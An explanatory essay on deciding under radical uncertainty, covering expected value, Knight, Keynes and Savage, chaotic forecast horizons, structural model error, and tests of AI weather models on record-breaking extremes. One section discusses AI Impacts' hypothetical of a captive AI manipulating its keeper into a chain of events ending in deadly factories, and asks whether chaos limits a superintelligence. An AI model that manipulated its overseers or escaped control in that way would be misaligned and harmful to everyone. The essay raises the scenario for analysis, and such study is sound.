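# Explicit models and human judgement under radical uncertainty: when automated high-stakes decisions can be trusted

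## What explicit models, radical uncertainty and judgement mean

Decision theory is the study of how to choose when nobody knows how things will turn out. One of its oldest distinctions is between choices that a person or machine can calculate from a list of possibilities and choices for which no complete list exists. The distinction matters to anyone deciding whether an automated system may act on its own in medicine, finance or war, because engineers build and test such systems on lists of possibilities or records of past events.

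A walker sees the grass move on the path ahead and must either go on or make a detour. If she has used the path for years, she knows that the movement means a snake about twice in a hundred times and the wind otherwise. She also knows roughly how much harm a bite would do and how long the detour takes, so she can work out which choice is better. If she has just arrived in a country whose animals she has never heard of, she must make the same choice without knowing how often the movement means danger, and the thing in the grass may be something she would never have thought to list as a possibility.

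### The parts of an explicit model

On the familiar path the walker has an explicit model. This is a description, which she has written out or could write out, of options, possible outcomes and their likelihood or value, from which she can calculate a choice. The options are the things she can do. The states of the world are the ways things outside her control may stand. *On rereading Savage* (Pawitan and Lee, 2021) explains that each state is described fully enough for her to compute what every option would lead to. A state need not lie in the future. In Pawitan and Lee's example, a person can still bet sensibly on a horse race that has already finished, as long as she has not heard the result. The snake, too, is already there or not there. Each pairing of an option with a state gives an outcome. The model needs a probability for every state and a value for every outcome.

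The expected value of an option a is the sum, over all the states s₁ to sₙ, of each state's probability times the value of what the option leads to in that state:

EV(a) = p(s₁) · v(a, s₁) + p(s₂) · v(a, s₂) + … + p(sₙ) · v(a, sₙ)

The probabilities add up to one, and the rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value, or the lowest expected cost if the values are costs.

*Rationally Biased Learning* (2017) sets out the snake-in-the-grass example in this form. The loss from a detour is the same whatever is in the grass, while the loss from walking on depends on what is there. Suppose that the detour takes 20 minutes, that the walker loses nothing by walking on if it is only the wind, and that she considers a bite as bad as losing 2,000 minutes. If the probability of a snake is 2%, walking on has an expected loss of 0.02 × 2,000 + 0.98 × 0 = 40 minutes. The detour takes 20, so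 she should take it. The two options have the same expected loss when the probability of a snake is 20 / 2,000, or 1%.

The values can measure things other than minutes or money. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone whose preferences among gambles are consistent in certain ways will choose as though maximising the expected value of some numerical quantity, which economists call utility.

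### Risk, ambiguity and radical uncertainty

The walker on her home path faces risk: she knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities.

Under ambiguity she knows the possible outcomes but not their probabilities. Suppose she is sure that only a snake or the wind can move the grass, and her evidence fits anything from one snake in a thousand movements to one in twenty. The break-even figure of one in a hundred lies inside that range, so walking on is the better choice at the low end and the detour is better at the high end. If the evidence instead fitted anything from two to five in a hundred, the ambiguity would not affect her choice, because the detour would be better throughout the range.

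Radical uncertainty is uncertainty in which nobody can list all the possible outcomes, so no complete set of probabilities can exist. In an example from *Decision Flexibility* (2013), a planner has to get a party of missionaries across a river. He makes a plan flexible enough to cope with a snapped oar or a sudden thunderstorm, but the boat springs a leak and sinks. Accused of planning badly, he answers that a leak was never under consideration when he drew up the model, because it was hardly more relevant than many other things he had left out. Adding leaks to the model afterwards is easy, but it does nothing about the next omission. A catch-all entry for "anything else" does little to repair the model either, because the planner could perhaps give it a probability but would struggle to put a value on an outcome he has not described.

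### Where the distinctions come from

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the American economist Frank Knight (1921) attributed the profits that competition does not eliminate to uncertainty that nobody can measure. He distinguished three ways to arrive at a probability: calculating it, counting past cases, and estimating it. One can calculate the odds for a perfect die, but has to count past fires to find the odds of a house fire. A champagne maker can also rely on past cases. A nearly constant share of his bottles bursts, so he treats the loss as a fixed cost, like wages. But a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory can neither calculate nor count, because too few past cases resemble his. He has to form an estimate, and then a separate estimate of how far to trust it. Knight called measurable uncertainty "risk" and kept the word "uncertainty" for the unmeasurable kind. He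 did not say whether the decider can list every outcome, so his "uncertainty" covers both ambiguity and radical uncertainty.

Knight did not think the boundary was sharp. Cases range by degrees from large groups of very similar fire risks to judgements that are nearly unique, and he doubted that anyone ever meets either pure extreme. Where similar cases are scarce, he thought one could instead count the decider's own past decisions in all sorts of situations. People rate managers this way and might rate an automated system this way too, though Knight added that such a record is evidence of the decider's ability only within a more or less definite field.

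John Maynard Keynes approached uncertainty through philosophy. His 1921 theory treated probability as a rational degree of belief, meant to be independent of personal preferences. Dow (2019), in *Risk and uncertainty*, reads Keynes as holding that knowledge is generally uncertain and that measurable risk is the special case. Keynes therefore considered an argument's weight, roughly how much evidence supports it, as well as its probability. His best-known statement on uncertainty is in *The General Theory of Employment* (Keynes, 1937), an article defending his book of the year before. He described roulette as not uncertain at all in his sense, life expectancy as slightly uncertain and the weather as moderately so. He contrasted these with the prospect of a European war, the price of copper in twenty years and the obsolescence of a new invention, about which he wrote, "We simply do not know."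 These last examples involve different kinds of uncertainty. The copper price is a case of ambiguity, because the possible outcomes are known and only their probabilities are missing. An invention may become obsolete because of something that nobody has yet conceived.

People still have to act, and Keynes thought they behave as if they had done the calculation. They treat the present as a better guide to the future than experience warrants, assume that current prices and opinion correctly sum up what is to come, and copy the majority. He expected conventions with so little basis to break down suddenly.

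The statistician Leonard Savage set out the most complete theory of the calculating kind in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (Binmore, 2017) summarises the result: a person whose preferences satisfy Savage's axioms behaves as though maximising expected utility with probabilities of her own, even for a horse race, where no objective probabilities are available. Savage confined the theory to what he called small worlds and thought it "utterly ridiculous" to apply it everywhere. He explained the limit with two proverbs, "Look before you leap" and "You can cross that bridge when you come to it". *Making decisions in large worlds* uses them to define a small world as one where one can always look before leaping, and a large world as one where there are bridges one cannot cross before coming to them. In other words, one can list all the options and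 outcomes of a decision problem in a small world but not in a large one.

Binmore explains why Leonard Savage limited his theory to small worlds. The axioms require only that a person's choices be consistent with one another, not that her probabilities be accurate. To become consistent, she has to imagine every piece of information she might later receive, ask what she would then believe, and revise her gut feelings until the conflicts disappear. She can finish this only in a small world. Savage thought even a picnic or a game of chess was too large, as his son Sam Savage (2020) recalls in *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy*. The chess example is a little awkward, since the rules fix every possible position and the only difficulty is how many there are. More computing power helps with that, but not with a possibility that nobody has conceived. Binmore's example is Newton, whom no one would blame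 for failing to explore whether velocities near the speed of light add up in the ordinary way.

The phrase "radical uncertainty" owes much of its current use to the economists John Kay and Mervyn King, who published *Radical Uncertainty* in 2020. They distinguish it from "resolvable" uncertainty and blame confusion between the two for, among other things, the financial crisis of 2007–2008 and the American escalation in Vietnam. *Risk, Uncertainty, and the Lies We Tell Ourselves about the Difference*, a review of the book in Law & Liberty, accepts the distinction and illustrates it with the coronavirus pandemic. Experts had been nearly certain for decades that some pandemic would come, but they had no basis for putting a probability on when it would come or which disease it would be. The reviewer objects to the book's evidence, however, because a list of decisions that went wrong with models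 does not show that people would have decided better without them. The objection is fair, and only a comparison of the two approaches on the same decisions could answer it.

Policy analysts use a related term, deep uncertainty, for situations where the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, how probable the outcomes are or how to value them. Deep uncertainty is broader than radical uncertainty in one respect, because it also covers cases where people have listed every outcome but disagree about what each is worth.

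The underlying dispute is about whether one can always give a probability. In the 1920s, Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti held that a person's willingness to bet reveals her degree of belief in any event. If she would pay up to $25 for a ticket that pays $100 if a certain candidate wins, and would sell the ticket at the same price, her probability that the candidate wins is one quarter. Pawitan and Lee write that anyone who accepts Savage's axioms must treat all uncertainties like ordinary probability. Knight, Keynes, and Kay and King argue instead that for some questions any such number has no basis.

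### Judgement

Leonard Savage could not state a rule for choosing the small world in which to calculate, and he thought the choice might be a matter of judgement and experience. Judgement here means deciding without a calculation that settles the answer, including deciding what the problem is and whether a model applies to it.

The walker did some of this before she calculated anything. She took her choice to be between the path and the detour, though she could also have waited or thrown a stone into the grass, and she decided to measure the losses in minutes. This framing comes before the formula, which works only on what she has put into it.

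Another part of judgement is noticing when a model does not fit the case. Sam Savage tells how, as a novice glider pilot, he watched the instruments and could not control the plane until his instructor made him look out through the windshield. He would choose the windshield over the instruments, but would rather have both. He also quotes William Perry, a mathematician who became US Secretary of Defense. Perry said he had never built a mathematical model for a hard problem at the Pentagon, because he lacked the time and data, but that his training made him think about things differently. Skill with models may therefore improve people's judgement even when they have no model to use.

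No calculation settles the choice that remains. In 1922 the Illinois Supreme Court had to decide whether a legislature could give public health boards wide powers. In a passage that Law & Liberty quotes, the court reasoned that a statute limited to named diseases would endanger lives, since probably no legislature in the country would have named the Spanish influenza before it struck. A statutory list of diseases is a small world, and the court allowed officials to act outside it.

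None of this makes judgement reliable. Knight wrote that we do a good deal of irrelevant mental rambling and then find that we have made up our minds. He thought the most striking feature of judgement was how prone it is to error. It is therefore safer to define judgement by what it does than by any inner process. This definition also leaves open whether a machine could do what judgement does, though several writers deny that it could.

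### Three kinds of AI decision system

Some automated systems run on written rules or on optimisation. Programmers write down the options, the conditions and an objective, and the computer applies the rules or searches for the option that scores best, as when a program plans delivery routes. Such a system contains an explicit model or, if it has only a bare rule such as "refuse loans below this income", the result of a weighing that somebody did beforehand. Smith (2016), in *Idealizations of Uncertainty, and Lessons from Artificial Intelligence*, had these techniques in mind when he wrote that AI depends on "fully enumerable spaces of future possibilities", a description that no longer fits AI in general. He argued that decisions based only on fixed rules or probabilistic models are bound to be brittle under radical uncertainty.

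A learned predictor with a cut-off instead uses a statistical model that engineers fit to past cases, such as scans with a known diagnosis or loans with a known outcome. The model gives each new case a score, and the system acts if the score is above the cut-off. If the walker had a camera that estimated the chance of a snake from the movement of the grass, her cut-off would be one in a hundred, as calculated above. The values are still explicit in the cut-off, but the reasons for the probability are not, because nobody wrote down why one movement scores three in a hundred and another scores a half. Those reasons are spread across perhaps millions of fitted numbers.

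A language model is a program that developers train on a very large body of text to continue text, and then adjust so that its answers score well with human raters or automatic checks. It can serve as an adviser, proposing actions for a person to take, or as an agent that runs commands, sends messages or places orders itself. It doesn't need a list of states, and it may well mention the leak in the boat without being asked. It can also write out an explicit model and calculate from it. A reader can then check the calculation, although the language model still chose what went into it.

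Learned predictors and language models are not explicit in the older sense, because they do not list the options, outcomes and probabilities in a form that an inspector could check for omissions. They still have the limits of the older models. Both learn from past data, which builds in the first of the habits Keynes described, and both are trained to improve a score that their developers set before the present case arose.

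Some systems fall between these kinds. *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (2026) examines Jev, a general "judgment model" that assigns a probability to each option on a short list, in one step and without task-specific training. "Judgment" here has a narrower meaning than the one above, because someone else has already drawn up the list. On its own, Jev solves 31% of the games in ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. It also correctly answers 99% of a set of questions built around a tempting wrong answer, and finds the best reply in 98% of games presented as payoff tables when it is given the opponent's move. The paper notes that the ALFWorld score shows how often Jev fails but not which decisions it gets wrong.

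## Working out how far ahead a chaotic system can be predicted

Even if an explicit model lists every outcome and follows the correct rules, it can be useless for a decision that depends on events too far ahead. In a chaotic system, small errors in knowledge of the present grow until the forecast is too inaccurate to use. One can often estimate how long this takes, and so find out whether any human or machine could make the forecast a decision needs.

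### Sensitive dependence and the forecast horizon

Chaotic systems have sensitive dependence on initial conditions, known as the butterfly effect. Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2018), in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*, distinguish a weak form from a strong one. In the weak form, every starting state has at least one other state arbitrarily close to it that leads to a very different future. In the strong form, almost all nearby states lead to very different futures, and the gap grows exponentially. The Lyapunov time is the time the gap takes to grow by a factor of e (about 2.7). It is typically under a second in networks of neurons that behave chaotically, according to AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023). For the rock circulating in the Earth's mantle, it is probably at least 100,000 years, so chaos there hardly matters to human plans.

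Exponential growth makes the forecast horizon easy to derive. Let e₀ be the error at the start, k the factor by which it multiplies at each step, and E the largest error the decision can tolerate. After n steps the error is e₀ · kⁿ, and the forecast stops being useful when this reaches E:

e₀ · kⁿ = E, so n = ln(E / e₀) / ln k

Jeffrey Heninger worked out an example for AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of artificial intelligence. Three round disks of radius R stand in a triangle on a flat, frictionless pinball table, with gaps of length L between them, and the player wants the ball to bounce among them for as long as possible. Two balls travelling on parallel paths a tiny distance d apart strike a disk at slightly different points, where the surface faces in directions that differ by at least d/R. Reflection doubles the difference, so the balls leave at an angle of at least 2d/R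 to each other. By the time they reach the next disk, they are at least 2Ld/R apart. Each bounce therefore multiplies a small error in the ball's position by at least 2L/R, which is 5 for disks of radius 2 cm set 5 cm apart.

Suppose the player knows the ball's position to within 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom. Twelve bounces multiply this error by 5¹², or about 244 million, to 2.4 cm. One of the two imagined balls could now hit a disk in the centre while the other missed it. With a tolerable error of 2 cm, the formula gives a horizon of 11.9 bounces.

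The number of bounces a player can predict grows only with the logarithm of the precision, so even large gains in precision add few bounces. A player who can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre can predict about three bounces. Placing it 1,000 times more precisely adds ln 1,000 / ln 5, or about four. Another 1,000-fold improvement reduces the error to the size of an atom and adds about four more.

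Heninger cites Heisenberg's uncertainty principle to argue that no engineering could reduce the initial error below the width of an atom. That probably overstates the principle's effect on something as heavy as a steel ball, because the quantum limit shrinks as mass grows. This makes little difference to his conclusion, though, because even an initial error ten million times smaller than an atom would extend the prediction by only ten bounces.

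### Whether more intelligence would help

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) apply the argument to a superintelligence, which they define as a machine with unlimited thinking power that still has to obey the laws of physics. In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that could calculate the entire future from complete knowledge of the present. Heninger and Johnson answer that knowledge of the present is never complete, and that approximate knowledge of a chaotic system allows only a short forecast. There are therefore some tasks that no intelligence can do well.

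The argument rules out one kind of story about dangerous AI. In AI Impacts' version, a captive system says something that slightly changes the tone in which its keeper speaks to the next person he meets. This starts a chain of events that no human could follow and that ends with factories able to kill everyone. Such a chain will include a chaotic process whose outcome no planner could foresee.

Yet some people are much better at pinball than others. Heninger explains that skilled players catch the ball with the flippers and then shoot it up a ramp that earns them many points and returns the ball to them. They earn most of their points where the motion is predictable, and keep the ball away from the disks.

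A capable machine could likewise choose plans that do not require long predictions of anything chaotic, so chaos offers little protection against one. People face the same limit and still plan a great deal. Showing that a machine could not do far better would require showing that people have already found nearly all the regularities worth exploiting, and the mathematics of chaos does not establish that. An agent can sometimes even remove the chaos. A double pendulum, which is one rod hanging from another, swings chaotically if left alone, but a fast enough vibration will hold it upright.

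The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that intelligence matters less the further ahead someone plans. They point to Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists have higher cognitive abilities than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. AI Impacts finds this only partly convincing, because chief executives may need other qualities, such as charisma, and many things that people do badly do not seem unpredictable in principle. It therefore doubts that people with narrow AI tools could keep up with a superintelligence. It seems reasonable to conclude that chaos rules out particular plans but leaves a machine's general ability an open question. A system's intelligence is no reason to trust a decision that depends on one exact sequence of events far beyond the prediction horizon.

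### When the model itself is slightly wrong

On the pinball table, the rules were exact and only the starting point was uncertain. In that situation, a forecaster can run the model from many slightly different starting points and count how often each result appears. Meteorologists call this an ensemble forecast. It can't predict the exact path, but it estimates the probability of each result, which may be enough to make a decision.

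A structural model error, which is an error in the form of the equations, can spoil the probabilities too. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace’s Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, illustrate this with fish in a pond. Laplace's all-knowing demon has two apprentices. The senior one knows the true equation but not the exact number of fish. The freshman is unsure of the number as well, and has only an approximate equation. Writing r for the density of fish as a share of the most that the pond could hold, he calculates each week's density from the last by the rule

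next r = 4r(1 − r)

The true rule blends nine parts of the freshman's rule with one part of another curve that has almost the same shape. The freshman's rule is never wrong by more than 0.005 in a single step.

Frigg and colleagues ran both rules from the same 1,024 starting points. The two sets of probabilities overlapped fairly well after two and four weeks. After eight weeks they barely overlapped, and the freshman gave high probabilities to pond states that did not occur. When they repeated the experiment from 2,048 different starting points, his eight-week probabilities were roughly right in only about a quarter of cases, and about as wrong as the first time in almost half.

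Even small errors in the probabilities can be expensive. In another experiment, the freshman opens a casino and offers odds based on his four-week forecasts, which had looked good. Nine gamblers, who know no more than he does, each start with £1,000 and bet a tenth of their money every round on events in a fixed band of odds. After 2,500 rounds, seven of them have at least £10,000. Frigg and colleagues also gave 2,048 such casinos £1 million each. Most failed within a few rounds, and none lasted beyond 40.

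Errors under the freshman's rule double at each step on average, so by the horizon formula an error of 0.005 grows to the whole range of r, from 0 to 1, in ln(1 / 0.005) / ln 2 = 7.6 steps, which explains the timing. A structural error acts like a measurement error that recurs at every step, so counting the fish more accurately cannot remove it. The freshman's probabilities misled him because they allowed for his uncertain count but not for the error in his rule.

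Frigg and colleagues call the problem the hawkmoth effect, by analogy with the butterfly effect. They expect it to be widespread among nonlinear models, in which effects are not proportional to causes, but they know of no rigorous proof. They still want anyone who forecasts with such a model to show first that it is structurally stable, meaning that a small change in its equations would change its behaviour only a little.

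Nabergall and colleagues deny that the pond example supports so general a conclusion. A model is not structurally stable if even one nearby model behaves slightly differently, whereas chaos in the strong sense requires almost every neighbour to end up far away. The solar system is not structurally stable, yet astronomers predict it very well. Nabergall and colleagues also object to how the example measures closeness. They prove that one can add any function to a model, scaled down far enough, and keep the one-step error as small as one likes. Some of these additions will ruin the forecasts and others will do no harm. The pond example shows that a harmful addition exists, but not whether the errors scientists actually make are of that kind.

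This objection is strong against the general claim, but much of the practical worry remains. Nabergall and colleagues themselves say that structural errors in models are the main source of error growth in weather forecasting. Between ten and seven days before Hurricane Sandy struck in 2012, the European ensemble predicted that the storm would come ashore at New York, while the American one predicted that it would go out to sea. The difference between the two models mattered more than any uncertainty about the starting conditions. Nabergall and colleagues conclude that one has to examine the evidence model by model. *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths* (Frigg and Smith, 2022) rejects the criticisms but makes a conditional claim that if a model's dynamics are structurally unstable, structural error limits the probabilities it can provide. The two sides still disagree about who bears the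 burden of proof, but neither gives a forecaster grounds to trust an ensemble merely because its equations are nearly right.

### What AI weather models changed

Weather forecasting also shows how easily people can misjudge the limits of prediction. Edward Lorenz, the meteorologist who made chaos famous, and others doubted that anyone could forecast the weather well from past data alone. One estimate was that it would take 10³⁰ years of data. AI models trained on about 40 years of data now match or beat the best physics-based models on many common measures. A network learns to predict the atmosphere's state about 6 to 24 hours ahead from its present state, and forecasters feed each prediction back in to forecast further ahead.

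Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, discuss why the old estimate was so wrong. It assumed that a forecaster would search the records for a day almost identical to today and copy what followed. People had taken the estimate for a fact about the weather, when it was about that method. Neural networks instead fit a smooth rule to all the records together, and they can apply what happened in one region to another.

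Meteorologists often use "butterfly effect" in a stricter sense than the one above, for systems in which smaller errors grow faster. In the atmosphere, an error in a single storm cloud grows much faster than one in a continent-sized pattern, so k is not constant. Suppose that an error takes four days to grow tenfold the last time, two days the time before that, one day the time before that, and so on. The total is always less than eight days, however small the initial error. Physics-based models reproduce this faster growth of small errors. In the AI models that researchers have tested for it, tiny errors grow at the same moderate rate as larger ones, so these models are chaotic but lack the butterfly effect in the strict sense.

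Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace both the networks' accuracy and their lack of a butterfly effect to coarse training data, which leave out the small, fast processes where errors grow quickest. A network trained on such data learns the average effect of those processes on large weather patterns without passing on their errors. They tested this in a toy atmosphere of 8 slow variables linked to 256 fast ones, training networks of identical design on data with different amounts of detail. The network trained on the full detail showed something like the butterfly effect, but it forecast the slow variables about seven times worse than the network trained on the coarsest data.

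Hassanzadeh and colleagues then tested Huawei's Pangu-Weather, which consists of four separate networks with steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. They counted a forecast as skilful for as long as its pattern of high and low pressure stayed well correlated with the real one. Forecasts remained skilful for 9.3 days with 24-hour steps and 2.0 days with 1-hour steps. Small disturbances grew much faster in the 1-hour network, as the explanation predicts. But that network needs 48 steps to forecast two days ahead, while the 24-hour network needs two, so its own errors have many more chances to accumulate. Hassanzadeh and colleagues note that the 1-hour network generates small-scale variation that its training data barely contain, and they do not claim that it shows the real butterfly effect. The toy atmosphere is better evidence because they could change its amount of detail while keeping the time step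 fixed.

Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, tested four newer models that produce ensembles by design. They compared 50 five-day forecasts from each with 50 from the European physics-based system, all starting on 26 June 2021. In all four models, errors spread from small scales to large ones, as they should, but Chen and colleagues conclude that the models still reproduce the rapid early growth of small errors poorly. The evidence for this conclusion is limited, partly because the test used only one starting date. Also, at a scale of about 400 km, three of the four models started with as much spread as the European ensemble, which had already reached its maximum, so there was no early growth to observe. NeuralGCM-ENS, a hybrid of physics and learned components, clearly failed, because it started with less than a tenth of that spread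 and did not catch up.

The 9.3 days is within the two weeks or so that meteorologists usually give as the limit for forecasting daily weather, so none of this shows that AI has overcome chaos. It does mean that nobody can find the atmosphere's horizon just by disturbing an AI model and watching what happens. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate*, cite studies in which AI models remained predictable beyond two weeks once researchers had optimised the starting conditions. The real atmosphere may be more predictable than people thought, or the models may be less sensitive than the atmosphere. The only way to tell which is to make forecasts in advance and check them against the weather. A model that is too insensitive may also produce ensembles with too little spread, making its forecasts overconfident. Good average scores would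 not settle the matter either, because AI models can do worse than physics-based ones on record-breaking events.

### What remains predictable

Chaos rules out predicting a system's exact path beyond the horizon, but averages and ranges can often still be predicted. Heninger and Johnson write that after about ten days, detailed weather simulations do worse than a guess based on the historical record for that place. According to Beucler and colleagues, AI models now rival physics-based ones at lead times of about a month when researchers score the probabilities the models give. Climate projections estimate how the statistics of the weather will change as greenhouse gases build up, not what the weather will be on a given day decades from now.

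By weeks 16 and 32, even the freshman's probabilities again resemble those from the true rule, because both have settled into the pond's long-run pattern. Frigg and colleagues warn that this will not happen with every model. Heninger and Johnson name two kinds of system in which the statistics themselves may be unpredictable. In one, the long-run pattern drifts chaotically over time. In the other, the system can settle into any of several patterns, depending on how it started.

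A chaotic system can be controlled even when it can't be predicted far ahead, because someone who keeps measuring and correcting it needs only short forecasts. If a pinball player could nudge the ball after every bounce, bringing the error back to a tenth of a millimetre each time, the error would reach only half a millimetre before the next nudge. Without nudges it would pass a centimetre after three bounces. AI Impacts makes the same point about seeding clouds to influence the weather, where the seeding would need to be adjusted every day as the uncertainties grew. The corrections have to come well within the prediction horizon and be strong enough to work.

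### Checks before relying on a forecast

Someone deciding whether an automated system may act on a forecast can start with how far ahead and how accurately the action requires it to predict. For example, if a system is to order the evacuation of a coast before a hurricane, and the evacuation takes three days, it must predict three days ahead where the storm will land, to within perhaps 100 km. The decision-maker then needs the system's record on past storms, using only information available at the time. If its errors averaged 25 km after one day and 50 km after two, they doubled each day (k = 2) and at that rate would reach 100 km on day three, leaving no margin. If the record is long enough, it is better to measure the three-day error directly, because k may not be constant.

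The record should also show the lead time at which the system's forecasts stop being more accurate than historical averages. Beyond that point, the averages are the better guide, even though a detailed forecast looks more informative.

A single model's ensemble cannot reveal an error that all its runs share, so it is worth running a second model built on different assumptions to see whether it would change the decision, as it would have before Sandy. If it would, the probabilities from either model are too precise to act on as they stand. Thompson and Smith argue in *Escape from model land* that decisions are more robust when based on people's best estimates of real-world quantities than when based on what is optimal in an imperfect simulation. In practice, that means widening the model's range by the size of its past errors.

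It also matters whether the action can be delayed or corrected later. A system that adjusts a reservoir's gates every hour can manage with a forecast of a few hours, as long as its sensors and gates keep working. A system that must commit today to a month of releases needs a plan that is acceptable across the full range of rainfall possible that month.

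## Checking whether the model fits the situation it will meet

A forecast can mislead even well within its horizon if the model behind it does not fit the present case. Conditions may have changed since the data were collected, people may react to the model, its list of outcomes may be incomplete, or the reasoning behind its numbers may be wrong. It makes sense to check for these problems in that order, because the ways of gauging missing outcomes work only if conditions and behaviour have stayed much the same.

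### Changed conditions

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases engineers built or tested a system on and the cases it now handles. Sometimes only the mix of cases changes. Suppose a diagnostic system is right about 99% of mild cases and 80% of severe ones. In a clinic where 90% of cases are mild, it is right 97.1% of the time. In a hospital where half the cases are severe, its accuracy falls to 89.5%, although it is as accurate as before on both mild and severe cases.

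Anyone who has the separate figures can work this out before the move. But the old figures are no guide if the link between signs and outcomes has changed, as when a new virus changes what a cough is likely to mean. They are not much more useful if the new cases are unlike any in the data. Weather forecasting is a good place to test that last situation, because forecasters have decades of records and soon learn whether they were right.

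### AI weather models on record-breaking events

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, collected every case in 2018 and 2020 in which the temperature or wind at a place went beyond its 1979–2017 record for that month. The year 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Each grid point counts separately, so a single heatwave can account for many of these. Across all weather, the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi mostly beat HRES, the European weather centre's high-resolution physics-based model, but on the records HRES beat all three at nearly every lead time. The AI models' errors also grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event broke the record, as if their forecasts had a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data. Zhang and colleagues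 took this as strong evidence that the models cannot extrapolate.

Part of the result comes from testing only on cases where a record was broken. Suppose the evidence fits 36°C and 42°C equally well, and the local record is 40°C. A network trained to minimise squared error will forecast the average, 39°C, which is too low whenever the record is broken. A model that always forecast 42°C would look perfect on the record days but be 6°C too high on the others. Statisticians call this problem the forecaster's dilemma. To address it, Zhang and colleagues ran a second test on cases where the forecast itself went beyond the record, and HRES did better there too.

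The lead author then joined a team that examined the scoring more closely. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared HRES with three AI models on the records of 2022. HRES generally beat the AI models when the score counted only days with records. At longer lead times, it did considerably worse than they did on a score that also penalises false alarms, although that score can weigh a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss. The errors for heat records were as follows.

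| Model | Share of records missed | Share of record forecasts that were false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics-based) | 47% | 65% |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% |

For every 100 actual heat records, HRES therefore misses 47 and raises about 99 false alarms, while Aurora misses 73 and raises about 11. A single ranking of the two models would hide that the better choice depends on the relative harm of these errors. HRES is better if a miss does more than about 3.3 times as much harm as a false alarm, as it easily might where heat kills people. Below that ratio, Aurora is better.

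All four models give one value for each place and time. An ensemble can instead give a record a probability, such as 10%, and AI ensembles have done much better than the single forecasts. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) tested two of them on heat records from 2022. Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in the European physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for the AI ensemble WeatherNext 2. A routine statistical correction lowered the physics-based ensemble's figure to 9–16%, but the AI ensembles still scored better once false alarms were counted.

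The size of that lead depends on which data the forecasts are checked against. Wessel and colleagues compared two standard reconstructions of 2022's weather. One contained 622,799 heat records and the other 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both. WeatherNext 2's advantage shrank, and at some hours disappeared, when it was checked against the reconstruction it had not been tuned to. It was still ahead when checked against thermometers at 5,778 weather stations, but it missed about half the records outright, while the physics-based ensemble missed 62–63%.

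In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) compared forecasts of events increasingly far beyond the local record. Two days ahead, four AI ensembles beat the physics-based one on heat by 18–34% at the record itself and by 55–62% at two local standard deviations beyond it. These results are weaker evidence against a cap than they seem, because only 28 cases in the whole year were that far beyond the record, and much of the gain came from days when no record was broken. Such days accounted for about 99% of WeatherNext 2's gain at the record boundary, and on days with records its forecasts were 3% worse than the physics-based ones. Results for cold were more convincing, because the AI models did better on the extreme events themselves, while results for wind were mixed.

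So the claim that AI models generally fail on events beyond past records is too strong, at least for temperature. There is still little evidence about the largest events.

### Storms missing from the training data

Weather that would set a record in London may be ordinary in Madrid, so a model trained on global data may already have comparable examples in its training set. To test a model on events unlike any in its training data, researchers have to remove the examples themselves. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this with the model FourCastNet in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but so rare that the training data contain no example. They trained some versions of the model on all the weather data from 1979 to 2015 and others on the same data without tropical cyclones of roughly Category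 3 to 5. For a control group, they instead removed an equal amount of data, chosen at random from the milder samples.

They then tested all the versions on 20 Category 5 storms. Stronger storms have lower air pressure at their centre, and Category 5 here corresponds to less than 970 hectopascals. The versions trained on all the data, and those trained with random samples removed, forecast the storms fairly well. The training data for the versions without strong cyclones contained no tropical pressure below 988 hectopascals, and those versions' forecasts barely went below 980. When started from a storm stronger than any in their training data, they forecast that it would weaken. All the versions forecast everyday weather about equally well, so the usual scores did not reveal the problem.

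Sun and colleagues also removed strong cyclones in only one ocean from the training data. Versions trained with no strong storms from the Western Pacific, but many from the Atlantic, still forecast that the Pacific ones would intensify. For 3 of 13 storms, they did about as well as the versions trained on all the data. Storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure had not helped, probably because wind and pressure are related differently in them.

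The same kind of transfer explains how two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, forecast Dubai's extreme rainfall of April 2024 five days ahead. The area around the city received 60 mm in 12 hours, almost twice the 33 mm maximum in the training data for that area, and both models forecast more than 50 mm. In *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) continued training GraphCast on data in which they had capped the rainfall of similar storms elsewhere at 30 mm. The model still predicted the circulation correctly, but its Dubai rainfall forecast dropped to just over 30 mm, so it had evidently been relying on heavier storms in other regions. Such transfer has limits, however. For five of the heaviest comparable rainstorms of 2020–2023, each with over 90 mm, GraphCast forecast only 30 to 60 mm, despite having trained on stronger ones.

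Operational systems are similarly uneven. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard et al., 2026) evaluated AI ensembles on 178 tropical cyclones. The best of them, FGN, predicted storm positions better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms in 2025 for which the two could be compared, but it still tended to underestimate peak winds. More suitable data may correct this. WeatherNext Cyclones was trained on a dedicated cyclone database as well as on general weather, and its developers report in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* that it forecasts intensity better than specialised regional models.

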